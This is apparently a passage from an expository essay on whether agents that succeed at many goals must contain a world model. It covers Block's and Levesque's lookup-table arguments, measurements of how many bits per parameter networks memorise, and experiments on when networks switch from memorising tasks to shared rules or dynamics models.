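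Block assumes that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10^1,500 possible conversations. The table needs fewer entries than this because the machine's replies are fixed, so only the judge's sentences have to be in the index, as McDermott points out. If the judge types half of the 100 sentences, that leaves 10^750 conversations, which is still far too many to store.

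Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if even an imaginary case fits it but clearly isn't intelligent. He adds that the machine might not violate the laws of physics, since matter somewhere in the universe might be infinitely divisible and therefore able to store unlimited information. Even if it does, he argues, the relevant laws for a theory of intelligence are those of human psychology, which the machine could obey.

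### A table for addition

Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, rejects this use of "possible in principle". His main target is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese writes convincing Chinese replies by following a book of instructions. Levesque thinks we know too little about what such a book would contain, so he replaces conversation with addition. In his *Summation Room*, a person who can't add is given twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sum.

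Book A is a lookup table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until they reach the page with the answer. Levesque agrees that this person isn't adding. But the book needs 10^200 entries, and he puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so each atom would have to store 10^100 entries. The usual estimate is closer to 10^80 atoms, which makes the book even less feasible.

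A partial table doesn't help much. In 2009, Levesque considered 10^20 numbers to be at the limit of what people could store. If all lists are equally likely, a table of that size has a one in 10^180 chance of containing the answer for a given list. A shop that adds up the same few orders every day, however, could manage with a short table. Sorting the numbers first, so that one entry covers every ordering of the same list, still leaves more than 10^181 entries in the full table.

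Other books produce the same answers with much less storage.

| Book | What it stores | Number of stored sums |
|---|---|---|
| A | The sum of every list of twenty numbers | 10^200 |
| B | Sums of two single digits, with rules for columns and carrying | 100 |
| C | Sums of two ten-digit numbers, with rules for keeping a running total | 10^20 |
| D | Sums of two two-digit numbers, with rules for columns and carrying | 10,000 |

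Book C resembles the single-cell tables with a counter. The person remembers a running total, so a table for two numbers can replace a table for twenty.

Levesque claims that anyone who learns Book B, C or D has learned to add, even if they don't know it's called addition. Book D treats each pair of digits as one digit in base 100, and Book C works in base ten billion. He thinks the difference is that someone can easily adapt these procedures to longer lists and longer numbers, which is impossible with Book A. He doesn't think the size of the table matters. Someone who only had to add two ten-digit numbers, and had memorised all 10^20 answers, still wouldn't know how to add.

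From this he argues that nobody could produce the right sums in the Summation Room without adding. When there are too many answers to store, he says, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. He thinks any procedure that does this for lists of any length deserves to be called addition, and he sees no reason to think an unrestricted conversation in Chinese would be easier to fake than sums.

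The numbers rule out Book A, but they don't prove the second step. Levesque bases that step on our ordinary idea of addition. For tasks without such a familiar procedure, it is less clear what a compressed method must contain to succeed. For instance, the courier robot's 10-gigabyte table replaces a 2.7-terabyte one without storing any transition probabilities.

Levesque also doesn't refute Block's point about definitions. A logically possible counterexample of any size is enough to refute the claim that sensible replies are intelligence by definition. McDermott quotes Copeland and Proudfoot, who argue that Turing never proposed such a definition. On their reading, he claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the test thinks, so a table that can't exist in that world is no objection.

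McDermott agrees that Turing wasn't defining thought, but he objects to Block's example for a different reason. He argues that even if such a table could exist, it wouldn't have to be unintelligent. If scientists had a program that modelled a human mind, another program could convert it into a table that gave the same replies, without programmers having to think them up. McDermott argues that this table would be an optimised version of the original program, and that anyone who attributes mental states to the original should attribute them to the table too.

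The same distinction applies to claims about world models. A table without a world model is a counterexample to the claim that every possible agent that succeeds at a family of goals must contain one, even if the table needs more bits than the universe can store. If the claim covers only agents that people could build, storage limits exclude that table, but not smaller tables that an agent can reuse for different tasks, such as the 200-megabyte table that is enough to reach the nearest cell in any set.

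## Do trained networks store tasks separately as the tasks multiply?

A neural network stores everything it has learned in its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Their count is fixed before training starts, so the network's storage capacity is limited and measurable. Researchers can therefore test the counting argument by training networks of the same size on more and more tasks. Networks that store each task separately should start to fail when the tasks fill that capacity, so networks that keep succeeding beyond that point must share something between tasks. In several experiments, networks seem to switch to a shared solution while they still have room for separate ones, but that solution isn't necessarily a model of any dynamics.

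### Capacity in bits per parameter

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the budget by training small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on data without any pattern. The networks had 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Each training example was a string of 64 symbols, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. One symbol takes log2 2,048 = 11 bits, so an example takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no rule can shorten it.

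A trained network gives a probability for each possible next symbol. With the network, we can encode a symbol of probability p in about −log2 p bits, so an example that the network has memorized well takes very few bits. If an example shrinks from 704 bits to 100, the network holds the other 604. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over all the examples. The total rose with the size of the training set until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.86 million parameters, for instance, held 25.1 million bits. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

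A policy table for the 100 by 100 grid takes 20,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with one million parameters can store 180 such tables, and storing all 10,000 tables would take about 56 million parameters. Storing the deterministic dynamics model would take only about 148,000 parameters.

The figure of 180 is a ceiling because it assumes all the capacity goes to the tables. A real network also needs capacity to find the right table and row. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the same method to a job more like filling in a policy table: learning a random label for each input. Their networks held about 0.785 bits per parameter, which would reduce the 180 tables to 39.

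Limited training time can reduce the number further. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a finished language model. On several models, adapters showed no measurable memorisation of the largest dataset after 16,000 training steps, although they memorised part of the smaller ones.

A network might still store slightly more than 180 tables, because Morris and colleagues note that training may miss the best parameter settings, which makes their measurements lower bounds on what a network could hold. The only certain limit is the space the parameters occupy. At 16 bits each, a million parameters can't hold more than 800 tables. Both figures assume that the tables have nothing in common. A much smaller network could handle all 10,000 goals if it learned a rule that covers them.

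### From stored tasks to a way of learning

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) reported an early experiment of this kind in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They made thousands of tasks out of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled all the images with one random transformation and shuffled the ten labels.

The first networks trained were ordinary classifiers, which saw one scrambled image at a time. The number of tasks they could learn grew in proportion to their size, as expected if each task takes up a fixed number of bits. The next were transformers, which saw a series of correctly labelled images before labelling a new one, so they could work out the task from the examples instead of remembering it.

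With few training tasks, the transformers memorised them all, and seeing examples of a task made no difference to their accuracy. With more tasks, accuracy improved as the examples accumulated, but only on tasks from training, so the networks were using the examples to identify a task they had stored. Large enough networks also improved on new tasks, but only after training on at least 2^13 = 8,192 tasks. After seeing 99 examples of a new task, one network trained only on scrambled digits labelled the next image correctly 74% of the time when the images showed digits and 62% when they showed clothing.

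Small transformers didn't generalise to new tasks, no matter how many tasks they trained on. When Kirsch and colleagues compared different types of network, the size of a network's working memory predicted success better than its number of parameters, probably because a network that learns from examples has to store the information they contain.

A network that fails to learn many tasks may have run out of training time rather than storage. With many tasks, the networks often made almost no progress for tens of thousands of steps and then improved suddenly. Some had still not improved when training ended at 50,000 steps. Training on more examples per step shortened the delay.

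This experiment can't show whether the networks switched before their storage was full, because nobody knows how many bits a network would need to memorise a task. Each task's transformation of a 28 by 28 image contains about 615,000 random numbers, but a network might memorise the task without storing all of them.

### A threshold in regression

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used tasks whose size is easier to count. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network sees up to 15 pairs of inputs and outputs, where each input x is also a list of eight numbers and each output y is w · x plus some noise. It then has to predict the output for the next input.

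There are two ideal ways to do this. A *memorising predictor* stores every w from training and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. *Ridge regression* is a standard formula that estimates w directly from the examples, so it needs no stored list and works for new tasks. The memorising predictor has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so a network that only minimised its training error would memorise.

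Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks matched the memorising predictor, while those trained on more moved towards ridge regression. To locate the switch, Raventós and colleagues gave the networks more examples of the same tasks. The extra examples made a network more like the memorising predictor if the number of tasks was below a threshold, and more like ridge regression if it was above, even though memorising would have given a lower training error.

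The next table compares these thresholds with the networks' capacity. The parameter counts are estimates based on each network's layers and width. The comparison uses 3.6 bits per parameter and allows eight bits for each number in a stored task.

| | Small network | Base network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 0.2 million | about 1.6 million |
| Capacity | 0.7 million bits | 5.7 million bits |
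| Number of tasks at the threshold | 2,048 to 4,096 | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Bits to store those tasks | 0.13 to 0.26 million | 1.0 to 2.1 million |
| Share of capacity | 19% to 37% | 19% to 37% |

On these figures, both networks stopped memorising with more than 60% of their capacity free. But at Song and Ye's rate of 0.785 bits per parameter, the list of tasks would fill 85% of the base network's capacity at the lower end of the range and wouldn't fit at the upper end. Storing the tasks more coarsely would make them fit but reduce accuracy.

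The threshold seems to depend on capacity only up to a certain size. The equal shares in the last row suggest that capacity matters, since the base network has eight times as many parameters as the small one and a threshold eight times as high. Making the small network wider or deeper also raised its threshold, but making the base network wider had no effect.

Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the networks were still memorising each task, but only approximately. They replaced each stored w in the memorising predictor with a range of nearby values, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The networks still did better than this predictor. Training the small network for four times as long didn't move its threshold. A penalty on large parameters, a common way to discourage overfitting, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

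Larger tasks need a longer list, but the threshold grew only moderately, from roughly 2^14 tasks with 8 numbers per task to 2^15 with 16 and 2^16 with 32. The network used for 32 numbers had about 9.4 million parameters. By the same calculation, the tasks at that threshold would fill about half of its capacity.

The similarity of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks and varied how similar the tasks were. Networks trained on many tasks that were too similar could handle new tasks within the same range but not outside it. A shared solution can therefore cover much less than the whole family of tasks.

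### Why networks switch before they are full

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade between accuracy and complexity. They express how strongly training favours memorising over the general solution as

γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − (complexity of memorising − complexity of the general solution).

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's error is on the training tasks. They measure each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data and raising the compressed length to a power β. They choose α, β and γ to fit the networks' behavior. The network should mostly memorise if the formula gives a positive number and mostly generalise if the number is negative.

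The memorising predictor's data includes the list of tasks, so the predictor's complexity grows with every task, while the general solution stays the same length. This comparison resembles the one behind the crossover size, with an extra term for accuracy. The formula doesn't directly include the network's size, so a network can learn the shorter solution even when it has room for the longer one.

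Early in training, N is small and complexity decides the outcome. As N grows, so does the accuracy term, and the network may return to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this at medium numbers of tasks, where networks first generalised and then gradually lost the ability to do so. The time before this loss grew faster than the number of tasks. To see why, suppose α is 0.5. If the complexity gap doubles and the accuracy gain stays the same, N has to quadruple before memorising takes over.

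Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, on a classification problem, and on predicting the colours of balls drawn from urns. It predicted the networks' outputs closely in all three, including for numbers of tasks and training steps that they hadn't used to fit its constants. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula represents as a weaker penalty on complexity. The formula's weakest part is its measure of complexity, because, as they acknowledge, a predictor's compressed length may not reflect how hard it is for a transformer to implement.

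Their results also cast doubt on the threshold that Raventós and colleagues reported. Even with many tasks, their networks moved slowly towards memorising, so the apparently permanent switch may only be a very long delay. But they acknowledge that the delay could become infinite when there are so many tasks that both predictors give nearly the same answers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) estimates a number of tasks at which the time needed to memorise appears to grow without limit. It also measures memorisation for each task and finds that a network can memorise only some of its tasks, so a single network may contain both a shared solution and a partial table.

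Song and Ye attribute early switching to the speed of learning. They trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, which works like arithmetic on a clock face. Each network trained on half of the possible questions and was tested on the rest. For the prime 113, memorising the training answers takes about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters at the storage rate they measured. Yet networks with more than enough parameters to memorise those answers often learned to answer the unseen questions as soon as the training ones.

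To find out why, they measured how long networks took to memorise random answers. The time rose exponentially with the share of capacity that the answers filled. By their fitted formula, filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes through the data, and filling half takes about 3,100. A network can therefore find the rule first even when it has enough room to memorise everything. In much larger networks, the same answers fill a small share of the capacity, so these networks memorise quickly and generalise only later, a delay known as *grokking*. The network size at which memorising and generalising take equally long correlated with the size at which grokking began, but the two sizes consistently differed.

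Morris and colleagues found, by contrast, that networks trained on ordinary text began to predict new text better only after the training set exceeded their capacity. The results may differ because a short rule answers every division question, but no short rule reproduces a collection of web pages. So whether networks switch early probably depends on both their capacity and how easily training can find a shared solution.

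### Agents trained on more goals and more maps

Experiments in reinforcement learning also show that more varied training helps agents handle new situations. *Latent learning* (2025) trained agents to navigate gridworlds, and they did much worse on its tests with 100 training maps than with 3,072. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most agents did better on unfamiliar tasks after training on more tasks.

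Training on more tasks can also interfere with what an agent has stored. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) compared agents trained in one indoor scene with agents trained in four. Those trained in four did better in new scenes but worse on the start-goal pairs they had practised. The suggested reason is that similar pairs require different routes in different scenes. These comparisons measure performance, not capacity, so they don't show whether any agent was short of storage.

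In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for dynamics in trained agents. Their agents learned values for several goals without building a model. An action's value is an average over the possible next states, so if the rewards and values are known, each goal gives one equation for the unknown transition probabilities. In the slippery corridor, each action can lead to four cells, so four suitable goals are enough to determine the four probabilities. If moves never fail, one goal can be enough, provided it gives every cell a different value.

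In a gridworld with four rooms, the researchers could recover the dynamics almost perfectly from one goal when moves never failed, four when there was wind, and 20 when the agent was sometimes teleported. For a simulated robot arm, four goals were enough, each a position for the arm to reach. The researchers then trained a new policy entirely inside the recovered model, and it was nearly optimal at reaching set speeds, which had never been among the original agent's goals. Better agents also contained more accurate dynamics (rank correlation 0.98).

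This is good evidence that agents can acquire the information in a dynamics model without being designed to. It doesn't show how agents store that information, because the calculation would work equally well on separate value tables.

### Table, shared rule or dynamics model

When a network succeeds at more tasks than it could store separately, it might have learned either a shared rule or a dynamics model. Ridge regression is a shared rule that works for any list w, but regression has no states or actions, so there are no dynamics to model. The experiments with scrambled digits and modular division have no dynamics either. They show that networks can replace a table with something more general, but not that an agent would replace it with a world model.

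The open 100 by 100 grid has both kinds of solution. Suppose a network with 100,000 parameters can reach all 10,000 goals by the shortest route. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 18 policy tables. Even if it used all 16 bits of each parameter, it could store at most 80, so it isn't storing a separate table for each goal. But it may have learned only to move along the row and then the column, a rule that doesn't record where each move leads.

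*From Memories to Maps* (2025) gives a less artificial example, in which transformers learned to find rewards in tree-shaped mazes. Learning was more stable there than in open gridworlds. The suggested explanation is that an agent in an unfamiliar spot can go back towards the root of the tree until it reaches somewhere it has been before. This works in every such maze and doesn't require predicting what any other move would do.

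Different tests separate different pairs of these possibilities.

| Test | Separate policy tables | Shared rule | Dynamics model with a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new goal in the same environment | No stored answer | Succeeds if the rule covers it | Succeeds if the model is accurate enough |
| A wall appears and the agent is told | Same moves as before | Same moves, unless the rule takes walls into account | New routes wherever the wall matters |
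| More time to think | No benefit | Usually no benefit | Can help if the search was incomplete |
| Predicting the result of a move the agent wouldn't make | No answer | Usually no answer | Gives a prediction |

Failure on new goals is weak evidence that an agent uses a lookup table, because an agent with a poor dynamics model could fail in the same way. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested how well networks trained as world models predict what happens when an agent pursues a new goal. Their predictions were often poor, even when the states and actions had all appeared in training in other combinations.

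*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Simple classifiers could decode the agent's future movements from its internal activity. This internal plan emerged during training together with the ability to solve more levels when given five extra steps to think before moving. A lookup table wouldn't benefit from those steps. However, the decoded movements show only the route the agent will take, and a dynamics model must also predict the results of moves the agent rejects.

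Stronger evidence would come from changing a prediction inside the network. Suppose researchers find the activity that represents where a move through a certain door leads, and edit it to represent the door as locked. If the network plans with a shared dynamics model, this one edit should change its route to every goal beyond the door and leave its other routes alone. The researchers would need a different edit for each goal if the network used separate policy tables, and they would find no prediction to edit if it used the row-and-column rule.
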